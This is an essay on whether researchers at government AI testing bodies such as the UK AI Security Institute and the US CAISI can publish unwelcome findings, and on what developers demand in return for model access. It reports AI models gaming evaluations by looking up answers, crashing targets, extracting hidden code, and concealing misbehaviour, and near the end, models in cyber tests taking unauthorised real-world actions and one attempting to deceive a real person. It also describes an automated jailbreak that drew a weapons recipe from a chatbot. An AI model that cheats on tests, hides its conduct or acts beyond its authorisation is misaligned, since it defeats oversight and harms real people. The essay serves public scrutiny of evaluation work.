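# Freedom to publish and research autonomy in government AI evaluation bodies

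## The government bodies that test AI models, and what freedom to publish means

A government AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI models itself and reports what it finds to government, to developers or to the public. Its staff look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and for weak safeguards, which are the training and filters that should make a model refuse requests for such help. Freedom to publish here means that the research team can release its findings and no one outside the team can block or change them, except for accuracy or on a stated, limited ground such as security.

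Governments began to build these bodies in 2023, largely because they could not check what AI companies told them. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) complained in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, that most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them and that no outsider could verify the results.

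The testing can be quite crude. In May 2026 a New York Times reporter watched four experts in London ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). The chatbot refused. The experts then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The newspaper described the test but agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons. Nearly every dispute about publication in this field is about what to withhold and who decides.

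### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the Prime Minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million in funding. The government made the team permanent as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, DSIT said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

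Ministers announced the institute in the 2023 paper, and no Act of Parliament established it. They presented it as an adviser that does not regulate companies, bears no responsibility for their decisions to release models, and does not certify any system as safe. They also promised that the institute would "appropriately share its findings" with policymakers, regulators, companies, foreign partners and the public, but the paper gives no rule for what counts as appropriate.

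The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. The government moved it there when it broke up DSIT, as set out in a fact sheet published on 22 July 2026, *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute's GOV.UK entry shows the change, but some other pages have not been updated. At the end of November, the institute's own website still named DSIT in the footer under *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, written by its two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Because the institute has no statute, a prime minister can move it to another department whenever they reorganise the government.

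The institute was close to the political centre even before the move. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until September 2026. She then stepped back to become the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This closeness gives researchers a hearing that most government scientists never get, but it also means they work near the people their findings may embarrass.

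The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in all, but the total is probably somewhat higher because the institute also has policy and operations teams. The newspaper also reported £360 million of government backing, which is a total over several years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million in October, without stating over what period.

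### CAISI

The American counterpart has had three names in under three years. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the Biden administration set it up in 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and technical standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it more of a focus on the potential of commercial AI, though Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) noted that it would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).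 The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is still the same organisation, and CAISI is the more convenient name for it.

CAISI has no statute either, although a bill to give it one cleared a House committee in June 2026. It advises but does not regulate. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit is to be industry's main point of contact in government, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. A voluntary agreement gives a testing body access to a model that the developer has no legal duty to provide. In May 2026 CAISI announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which also allow for testing in classified settings. It also reported that it had completed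 more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The following month the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments.

Reports put the centre's funding at either $10 million or about $15 million, depending on whether they count a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, also counts a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, split across two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million.

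The same ambiguity explains why comparisons with Britain vary. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 Associated Press report, puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, £66 million is about $88 million, which is just under six times $15 million and nearly nine times $10 million. For staff there is only Transformer's ratio, which gives UK AISI more than three times as many people as CAISI. That would mean CAISI has about thirty people if the British total is near 100, and more if that total is an undercount.

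CAISI formally answers to the Commerce Secretary through NIST, whose head is also CAISI's acting director, but two news reports suggest that some of its officials may now answer to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report of 12 October 2026 by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Four weeks later, AP wrote that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

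### The EU AI Office and the international network

The EU AI Office is the only regulator in this group. The European Commission created it in early 2024 inside its own digital-policy department, so it answers to the Commission and not to any national ministry. The Commission funds it from the EU budget and planned at launch for more than 140 staff. The EU AI Act of 2024 gives it legal authority to supervise the makers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and access to a model for evaluation, and the Commission can impose fines. It therefore depends far less on companies' goodwill than UK AISI or CAISI does. But what it learns may become evidence in a case against a company, and the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

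Several other governments have smaller or newer institutes. The New York Times lists those of Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. Australia's opened in 2026. Many of them, though not China's, cooperate in a network that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By February 2026 the AI Security Institute was calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which drops the word "safety". Members run joint tests, including one in July 2025 on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and UK AISI announced both evaluations on its website.

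### Five freedoms that often run together

Calling one of these bodies independent can mean that its researchers have any of five freedoms: to choose the question, choose the method, reach their own conclusion, publish it, or talk about it in public. Researchers can have some of these freedoms without the others.

Governments decide much of what these bodies study in advance, by setting their remits. NIST directs CAISI towards "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and towards the capabilities and hidden flaws of foreign adversaries' systems. A CAISI researcher who wanted to study whether chatbots sway voters would struggle to fit the project within that remit, whereas UK AISI has a research area for AI's influence on people's views. In 2023 DSIT named biased outputs and systemic discrimination among UK AISI's early priorities, but neither appears among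 the examples of research areas the institute now gives.

The choice of method depends more on companies. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. According to The New York Times, UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained. They therefore cannot use methods that require this information, however much freedom their own government gives them.

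Freedom to reach a conclusion means that researchers can write down what their data support, including that a test was inconclusive. Critics of CAISI's new ties to the White House told AP that they feared for this freedom in particular, because officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. So far, this is only a fear about what the arrangement makes possible. Research autonomy means control over the question, the method and the conclusion together.

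A government body can test models without being free to publish the results, as CAISI's recent history shows. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer that the centre was testing frontier models as it always had, at a time when it could no longer release its assessments. UK AISI publishes regularly, but The New York Times found that it also keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Some of that secrecy may be prudent. It could also be selective publication, which means releasing or withholding results according to their content or whom they concern, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart.

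Speaking in public means giving interviews and conference talks, answering legislators' questions, and openly disagreeing with a superior's account of one's own work. A government body can post a report on its website and still forbid the staff who wrote it to discuss it. Two former officials described CAISI's new reporting line to AP only on condition of anonymity, because they wanted to protect staff still working there from repercussions.

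### From test to publication

Suppose a team at one of these bodies is testing a model before its developer releases it, which is called pre-deployment testing. After six hours of prompting, the model stops refusing and produces a workable plan for attacking a hospital's computer network. The team wants to publish a report on the day the model comes out.

The director or minister who sets the agenda could have prevented this finding months earlier by leaving attacks on hospitals off the list of priorities. Nobody would have run the test, so there would have been no report to suppress.

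The company that granted access may have secured prior review, which is the right to read the report before release. It may also have the right to comment on, delay, redact or veto the report. Researchers know that even without a veto, a company under a voluntary agreement can refuse to provide its next model.

The security reviewer has to judge whether the report contains an information hazard, which is true information that would help someone do harm if published. The prompts that defeated the safeguards very likely qualify, so the reviewer may cut them, delay the report until the developer has fixed the model, or restrict the whole document to readers inside government.

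The political superior controls publication clearance, the approval a report needs before release, and can refuse it or leave the request unanswered until the launch is no longer news. Some agencies try to prevent this with a scientific integrity policy, a set of written rules against political interference in research and its communication.

A report that fails at one of these points may still be useful. UK AISI's testers pass what they find to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back, and none of that requires publication. The finding may also appear in the system card, the document in which a developer reports the tests and risks of a model it is releasing. Transformer noted that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. But the developer writes the system card, so the public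 reads the finding as described by the company whose model failed the test.

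## Why researchers want the right to publish unwelcome findings

An unpublished finding can still reach the developer, ministers and the security agencies, who may be the readers who matter most. Researchers who want to publish therefore have to explain what publication achieves that private reporting does not. The oldest answer is that secrecy is bad science, and the best-known version of that argument comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton.

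### Merton's norm of open communication

Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described four norms that he thought scientists felt bound by. One was "communism", by which he meant common ownership of scientific findings. Because scientists build on each other's work, he argued, their findings belong to everyone and the discoverer keeps only the credit. "Secrecy is the antithesis of this norm; full and open communication its enactment," he wrote. His example of secrecy was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left important discoveries unpublished. People admired Cavendish's talent, but Merton thought they also disapproved of his silence, even though he had no ulterior motive.

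Merton claimed that the norm helps science produce reliable knowledge and that scientists believe it is morally right. He admitted that nobody had codified it. He inferred it from what scientists wrote and what made them indignant, and he thought individuals absorbed it to varying degrees as a "scientific conscience". Sociologists have since identified a counter-norm of secrecy. *Counter Norms*, a university lecture by Mallick, describes scientists who guard their newest findings so they can be first to publish or patent them.

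The norm supports government researchers less than it first appears to. Merton described a duty that scientists owe one another, but he did not argue that employers must let them fulfil it. A civil servant who accepts confidential work has also taken on a competing duty. Merton saw a similar conflict in wartime, when loyalty to a country competes with the idea that science has no nationality.

### What staff have said

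UK AISI advertises publishing as one of the job's many attractions. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026, was for researchers to attack the safeguards of AI models. The institute looked for peer-reviewed publications at leading conferences and described research scientists as people who lead by "picking the questions, designing the experiments, and owning the conclusions". The benefits included "opportunities to publish and collaborate externally", a phrase that also appears on its general careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. An opportunity to publish is less than a right, and the institute does not explain in either place who decides whether a paper is published.

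Other recruiting material emphasizes different benefits. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* advert promises "substantial freedom to shape independent research agendas", which is freedom to choose questions. The institute's home page lists funding, computing power, priority access to top models and a talented team as benefits for recruits, but not publishing.

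The fullest personal account comes from Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist until 2026. In his 2024 post *Why I joined AISI*, he gave two reasons for leaving Google DeepMind: safety research was moving too slowly, and he thought he could achieve more in government than in a company's safety team. He saw "immense value in lifting risks and uncertainties into the open" so that society and governments could make informed decisions. This is close to an argument for publication, but he did not name freedom to publish as a reason for joining.

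In his farewell post, *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he had once thought most safety research belonged inside AI companies but had changed his mind. He now believed that company teams work within a fairly narrow range of strategies, so independent research matters. He also thought the institute had earned more "operating freedom" within government by producing good results. He was leaving for family reasons. Both posts end by inviting readers to apply for jobs, so he would be unlikely to complain about clearance in them.

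American staff have said much less in public, and none of CAISI's researchers appears to have explained on the record why publishing matters to them. The closest statements are about a red-teaming exercise (a deliberate attack on AI systems to find their weaknesses) that NIST held in 2024. An outside participant complained in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the resulting report "was never published", noted that this was January 2025, and told readers to draw their own conclusions. The participant was delighted when Wired magazine reported the story instead. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, several people told Wired that officials had held back the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee added that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President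 Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

### Five arguments for publishing

These statements are only part of the case for a right to publish. The full case has five arguments, which would justify rather different rights for researchers.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
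| Error correction | Every testing team makes some mistakes that it does not notice. Outsiders can find mistakes only in work they can read. | The team should publish its results and methods. |
| Protection | A warning prevents harm only if it reaches someone able and willing to act. The first person to receive it may be neither. | The team must be able to warn others. |
| Credibility | A reassuring report carries weight only if the same body could have published an alarming one. A body cannot do that if a minister or company can stop the alarming report. | A body that wants public trust needs freedom to publish. |
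| Career | Employers judge researchers by their publications. Researchers who cannot publish leave with little to show for their work. | A testing body should let its staff publish. |
| Conscience | Some researchers believe it is wrong to hide a serious danger. A duty of silence may force them to hide one. | They need freedom to disclose such dangers, or they will refuse the job. |

### Error correction

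Mistakes in AI testing are easy to miss in a headline. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada for the international network of institutes, gives the example of two models that correctly answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions. On a different set of similar questions, the first model could be expected to score anywhere from 74 to 89, so the test may not show which model is better. A minister who saw only the two scores could announce a winner, and nobody outside would be able to object. The department recommends as much transparency as possible by default, partly so that other researchers can find such flaws.

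Two published results on DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, show how readers can use such detail. CAISI put the model about eight months behind the leading American ones, using nine sets of test questions across five fields. The AI Security Institute tested only hacking skills and found the model about as good as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The results do not contradict each other, because they cover different skills. Both bodies published what they had measured, so readers can avoid the easy mistake of quoting either result as the overall gap between China and the United States.

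Insiders also find errors. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, described how the centre searched its own past tests and found that some models had cheated. Some had looked up answers online, and others had crashed a target computer when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it. CAISI's staff found these problems without outside help and published them so that other testers could check for the same problems. The case for outside scrutiny therefore rests on the more modest premise that outsiders will catch some mistakes that insiders miss.

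The outsiders do not have to be the general public, either. The Canadian department suggests reporting at three levels of detail, for the public, for trusted bodies such as other governments' institutes, and for the developer. It also advises testers to withhold a large share of their questions, because developers may otherwise train new models on them and make the test useless. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* likewise says that the institute cannot publish the full scope of its methods. These limits are compatible with the error-correction argument, provided that some of the experts who see the full work do not answer to the same minister as the people who did it.

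### Protection

When evaluators find a weak safeguard, the developer is usually best placed to fix it. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". If the developer hears first and is able and willing to fix the weakness, publishing the finding would add little, and doing so before the fix could help an attacker.

Many people may need to prepare for a model's dangerous capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI released its own findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely. People running computer networks in thousands of organisations needed that warning, and no private briefing could have reached them all.

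American organisations must now rely on the government to pass on such warnings. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times, CAISI was still coordinating with other agencies after the order to stop publishing. Federal agencies can therefore still learn of a danger from CAISI, but a hospital will hear of it only if an agency decides to pass it on.

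The protection argument does not always require publication. A confidential warning to a legislative committee, an auditor or a second agency could also protect people, as long as someone there could act on it. Publication becomes necessary when too many people are at risk to brief them privately, or when everyone who could receive the warning in private has a reason to suppress it.

### Credibility

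The first premise of the credibility argument is too strong. If testers write honest reports and a minister can block a report but not edit it, a reassuring report is still good evidence about that model, and the public should worry about models with no published report. The premise does hold if superiors can change the wording, if staff soften a report to get it through clearance, or if a body runs ten tests on a model and releases only the three that the model passed. Outsiders usually cannot rule out these possibilities, so they have reason to discount reassuring reports as well.

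The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applied this reasoning to the White House in August 2026, after the news site Axios reported that the administration would not release its updated framework for voluntary AI testing. Cato argued that evaluations are meant to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims, and that a secret evaluation lets people suspect favouritism. It saw the same problem with unfavourable government verdicts, such as the export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, because a company that loses out can allege a political motive and nobody can check the claim. Cato accepted that the government should withhold details useful to attackers, but saw no justification for hiding the criteria.

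The New York Times reported that UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, so the institute can deliver bad news about companies. Delivering bad news about the British government would be harder. For example, a report that a model already in use in government offices leaks confidential data would embarrass the ministers who bought it.

CAISI's record since June 2026 is harder to interpret. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) at its release, but less capable than the leading American models. The assessment uses market figures from 17 July, so the June order did not stop every assessment. One report is not enough to establish a policy, but if CAISI can publish on Chinese models and not on American ones, readers cannot take the absence of a report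 on an American model as good or bad news.

The credibility argument does not depend on researchers' freedom to publish. If a rule required every completed test to be published in some form within sixty days of a model's release, a reassuring report would keep its full credibility even if the researchers had no say over publication.

### Career and conscience

UK AISI's hiring shows that employers in this field judge researchers by their publications. The institute wants applicants with a record of peer-reviewed papers, so a tester who spent three years there on unpublished work would look weaker by that standard. Merton argued in 1942 that scientists are rewarded with recognition, which depends on publication. Wage studies could test whether researchers accept lower pay in exchange for the chance to publish.

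But researchers can get the publications their careers need without reporting unwelcome findings. The Misuse Red Team has published on automated attack methods, the poisoning of training data and ways to defend models that customers can retrain. Its members can build a strong record from such papers while the institute keeps its findings about a particular company's product private. The career argument therefore supports a generous policy on technical papers but provides almost no reason to protect the publication of an embarrassing report.

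The conscience argument would justify protecting exactly those embarrassing reports, but it has less evidence behind it. Merton's idea of a scientific conscience suggests that some researchers feel real guilt about hiding a danger and others feel little. No one at UK AISI or CAISI is known to have resigned over a suppressed finding, although anyone who did might well have kept the reason private. People in the wider field sometimes quit their jobs to speak out. AP reported that an Anthropic engineer resigned in 2026 and warned about the dangers of AI development, and that Trump then made a series of policy changes.

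Researchers who sincerely follow their conscience can still be wrong about the facts, and publishing a misread test result may cause a panic. Even a correct result may give attackers a useful hint. The argument from conscience therefore justifies a right to refuse work, to resign, or to report a serious danger to someone higher up. It does not by itself justify publishing whatever the researcher thinks best, and it does not cover findings that are merely embarrassing.

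### The case for leaving the decision to ministers

People who would leave publication to ministers argue first from democratic accountability. Readers take a report from a government body as the government's position. A warning about an American model could move share prices or strain relations with an ally, and the minister would have to explain it to Parliament. Voters can remove a minister but not a researcher, so a researcher with the final say on publication would hold public power without answering for it. Rishi Sunak, who created UK AISI as prime minister, told The New York Times that checking AI companies' work is "the job of democratic institutions". On this view, elected politicians speak for those institutions.

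A government must answer for what is published in its name, so the career and conscience arguments do not justify publishing in that name. A need for publications or a private sense of duty does not give a researcher authority to speak for the government. The error-correction argument still holds, because researchers can publish under their own names with a notice that the paper is not government policy. The credibility argument also holds, because a minister who must answer for a bad report has an obvious motive to stop it.

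The protection argument still applies wherever a minister might keep a warning secret, because legislators and voters can hold ministers to account only for what they know about. In the United States, members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped only in August 2026, two months after the order. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House cyber office later declined to hand over key documents about its testing framework. The office had reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents.

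Private advice may also change more than a public report does. In its research agenda, UK AISI lists three main ways its work has an effect: briefing decision-makers, shaping international standards and helping developers improve their models. None of these depends on the public reading its work. Irving recalled that within days of his arrival, officials asked him to help word the Seoul Commitments, the safety pledges AI companies made at a 2024 summit, and he told readers that much of the institute's work happens behind the scenes. Ministers would soon stop asking for advice if they expected all of it to appear in the newspapers. Some people similarly told AP that moving CAISI closer to the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

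If the adviser has a willing listener, this defeats the protection argument. It also answers the conscience argument, since a researcher whose warning has worked has little left to disclose. But both points depend on the listener. The Straits Times' *'Little lily pads'* (2026) cited two former officials and one current official who said, without naming the topics, that some American intelligence analysts now avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views because they fear retaliation. Intelligence analysis is not AI testing, but the example shows how private advice can fail when unwelcome advice is dangerous to give. The error-correction, credibility and career arguments hold whether or not the listener is willing, because outsiders cannot check a private memo, draw reassurance from it or judge a job applicant by it.

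Another reason for discretion is that evaluators need companies' cooperation. UK AISI and CAISI depend on voluntary agreements, and a company that expects public embarrassment may share fewer technical details, offer a more restricted version of its model, or decline to provide the next one. Testers who are free to publish would then have fewer findings worth publishing. A confidential arrangement that uncovers twenty flaws and gets them fixed could easily protect more people than an open one that uncovers five.

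That reasoning is plausible, but the public evidence for it is mixed. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos, and it published its findings within a week. Google DeepMind had already expanded its research partnership with the institute, knowing that it publishes regularly. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, argued for a stronger CAISI in June 2026, just as the White House was stopping the centre's public reports. These companies evidently tolerate some publication. That may be because the institutes keep the worst findings private, which outsiders cannot check.

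The need for candour therefore outweighs the error-correction and protection arguments for immediate and complete publication. Both arguments still support publication after the developer has had a fixed time to make repairs. The career argument is hardly affected, since technical papers need not name a product. Researchers who object to hiding a danger will object just as much when a company asks for silence. The credibility argument is unaffected, because a body that promises silence in return for access becomes less able to reassure anyone.

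Finally, officials must be politically impartial. The Civil Service Code requires UK AISI's staff to serve governments of any party equally well. A researcher who releases a damaging report a week before an election, or gives interviews attacking a minister's AI policy, is taking part in party politics, whatever their motive. The next minister may then appoint people for loyalty rather than competence, and the institute would lose the independence its researchers were trying to exercise.

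Impartiality is a strong reason to limit interviews and campaigning by staff, and it defeats the conscience argument for allowing them. It does not affect the career argument, because few technical papers help or hurt a party. It also does little to weaken the error-correction, protection and credibility arguments, as long as publication follows a fixed timetable that nobody can adjust to suit a party.

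Withholding findings can also be political. If Wired's sources were right, officials withheld the 2024 red-teaming report to avoid offending the incoming administration. The Decoder pointed out that in July 2025 that administration issued an AI action plan calling for the same kind of red-teaming exercise.

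## What companies can demand in return for access

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can order a company to hand over a model, so a developer can set conditions on access or refuse to supply the next model.

This bargain dates from the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced that governments and companies had agreed to test models together before release. This testing is still voluntary in Britain. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually follow. A month later, the government had announced nothing mandatory.

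Government testers get early access to the model. In return, the company gets skilled testing at the government's expense, time to fix faults, and the right to say in its system card that a government examined the model. A company that withdrew would lose these benefits, which gives the testers some leverage. But that leverage is limited, because the company can launch a model without their tests and they can't test an unreleased model without its cooperation.

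### From fact-checking to veto

Suppose again that a team gets a model to produce a workable plan for attacking a hospital's network and sends its draft report to the developer. The rights the developer has secured determine what happens next.

If the developer may only check facts, it can point out that the evaluators tested an outdated version or misdescribed a safeguard. The evaluators decide whether to make the correction, and true findings stay in the report. The developer still benefits, because its press office learns of the findings before publication and can prepare a response.

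A right to comment lets the developer argue about what the finding means. It might object that the attack took six hours of expert effort and that its monitoring would have caught the user within minutes. These may be good points, and the testers may print them beside the finding. The testers are free to reject them, but the developer also decides whether they get the next model. In that position, they could easily change "the safeguards failed" to "the safeguards could be stronger" without being asked.

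A developer can demand the right to delay publication of the findings. A fixed delay of thirty days gives it time to fix problems before they are made public. If the delay has no limit, the developer can keep asking for more time, which works much like a veto. Even a short delay can make a pre-deployment report much less useful if hospitals choose the model in the weeks after its launch.

A developer with a right to redact can change what a report means by cutting a short passage. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as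 failure and above 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. OpenAI let the passage on cheating stand, but a developer that cut it would leave readers with one seemingly reliable number, without making any sentence in the report false.

A developer with a veto can block the whole report. It may never need to, because testers who expect a veto can write a report the developer will accept.

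The grounds on which a developer may block or redact findings matter as much as the power to do so. A veto limited to trade secrets would not block the hospital finding, which reveals none. A right to redact anything "confidential" could let the developer remove the finding completely if the agreement treats everything an unreleased model produces as confidential.

### The terms that are public

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from several of its contracts with private testers. Testers may use their work in academic publications if the use is not commercial and discloses no confidential information, but they must first submit the text to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing", which gives OpenAI a veto. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts do not restrict it to those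 grounds.

Under these contracts, confidential information includes any model that OpenAI has not released to the public by the time the tester wants to publish. It also includes the model's outputs and any work the tester created by using it. Waiting for the launch therefore helps only with the version that OpenAI launches. Testers often work on an earlier version, or on one with its safeguards removed, and OpenAI may never release either. Their findings about those versions could remain confidential long after the public has the finished product. In one excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except those for trade secrets. By then, customers will probably have moved on to newer models.

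Another excerpt makes the agreement's terms confidential too, so a tester bound by it would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what control OpenAI has over the report.

A government may have negotiated better terms. In the same post, OpenAI mentioned its work with UK AISI and CAISI separately from these contracts, so the excerpts indicate what one company asks for but not what either government accepted.

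Neither the British nor the American government appears to have published the clauses that govern publication in its testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It is therefore not publicly known whether these companies see a draft, how long they can hold it, what they can cut and on what grounds, or whether they can stop its publication. The British government's announcements are more general. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, from February 2025, publicised an agreement with Anthropic about using AI to help the economy grow. The AI Security Institute announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department deleted its web announcement of CAISI's newest agreements, reducing even the general information available about them.

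Outsiders can infer a little about these terms from how the bodies behave. UK AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos within a week, so Anthropic either had no right to a long delay or did not use it. Outsiders can't tell from the quick publication whether Anthropic had anything redacted, because a week is long enough for a company to remove material.

### What METR disclosed about OpenAI's review

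METR has been unusually open about company review. Its August 2025 report on GPT-5 included a "note on independence", and METR staff member Lucas Sato later listed in an online discussion what METR had redacted. METR had removed details of an "assurance checklist" of points it had asked OpenAI to confirm, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

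Readers have to take his word for this, though METR would risk a good deal by lying about it. Even if the conclusions survived intact, the cuts made the evaluation harder to check, because another expert would want the extracts from a model's reasoning to see whether METR had read them correctly. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada advises evaluators to publish enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits, and for other testers to repeat it where feasible.

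METR disclosed in its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. It had disclosed the same condition in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

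METR also defended the arrangement, arguing that developers can tell testers more if they know the details will go no further. METR thought it "very reasonable" for developers to check a draft for accidental leaks. This is a strong argument for some form of prior review. OpenAI had given METR a version of the model without safeguards, access to the model's unedited reasoning, and accounts of incidents inside the company. If a company could not protect this material, it would probably share much less of it, and the evaluation would be worse.

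However, METR's conclusions rested partly on the same material. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the model's misbehaviour, and took this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If the same records had alarmed METR, OpenAI could lawfully have blocked that conclusion. The reassurance therefore deserves less weight than one OpenAI had no power to block. It still deserves some weight because OpenAI also approved unfavourable findings. METR reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and that the model concealed misbehaviour.

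Money seems to matter less than access here. OpenAI offers to pay outside testers and promises that no payment depends on the result. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models.

A tester can also work without the company's cooperation by waiting until the model is released. METR evaluated two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in early 2025. Governments can do the same, and CAISI needed nobody's consent to test Chinese open-weight models. But testers who wait cannot warn anyone before the launch. They also have only the access an ordinary customer has, unless the developer has released the model's files.

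### The testers' report and the developer's system card

A testing body chooses the words of its own report, subject to the developer's rights and to clearance by its own government. The developer writes the system card and decides which findings go into it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, surveyed AI companies about their safety practices. OpenAI answered that it reports outside testers' findings in system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

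A developer's account of a test can be better than the testers' own. When a reader asked which version of GPT-5 METR had tested, Sato agreed that METR should have specified it and pointed out that OpenAI's system card was clearer. The card also comes out with the model, when customers and journalists are paying attention, so a testing body's findings probably reach more readers there than in a technical paper.

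When a developer reports testers' findings, it can reduce twenty pages to a sentence, describe the fix at greater length than the flaw, or leave a finding out. Readers can notice this if the testers have also published their own report. UK AISI's findings appear both in developers' reports and in its own. CAISI lost its own outlet for assessments of American models in June 2026, so the public can now learn about its tests of those models only from other sources.

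The system cards that Transformer checked did not credit CAISI with finding any vulnerabilities, so they have not filled the gap. CAISI may have found none, the companies may have left them out, or CAISI may have asked to keep them private. These explanations would reflect very differently on CAISI and the companies, and only a report from CAISI itself would let outsiders tell which is true.

### Whether dependence silences the testers

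UK AISI needs access from AI companies, but it still published a 35-page technical report in August 2026 on serious incidents involving their models. The Cypriot news site Philenews described the report in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. During cybersecurity tests, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the real internet against real people and organisations. This happened in 10 of the 122 evaluations the institute examined. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the incidents. In the most serious one, it tried to deceive a real person, and this was the most serious unprompted attempt the institute had recorded.

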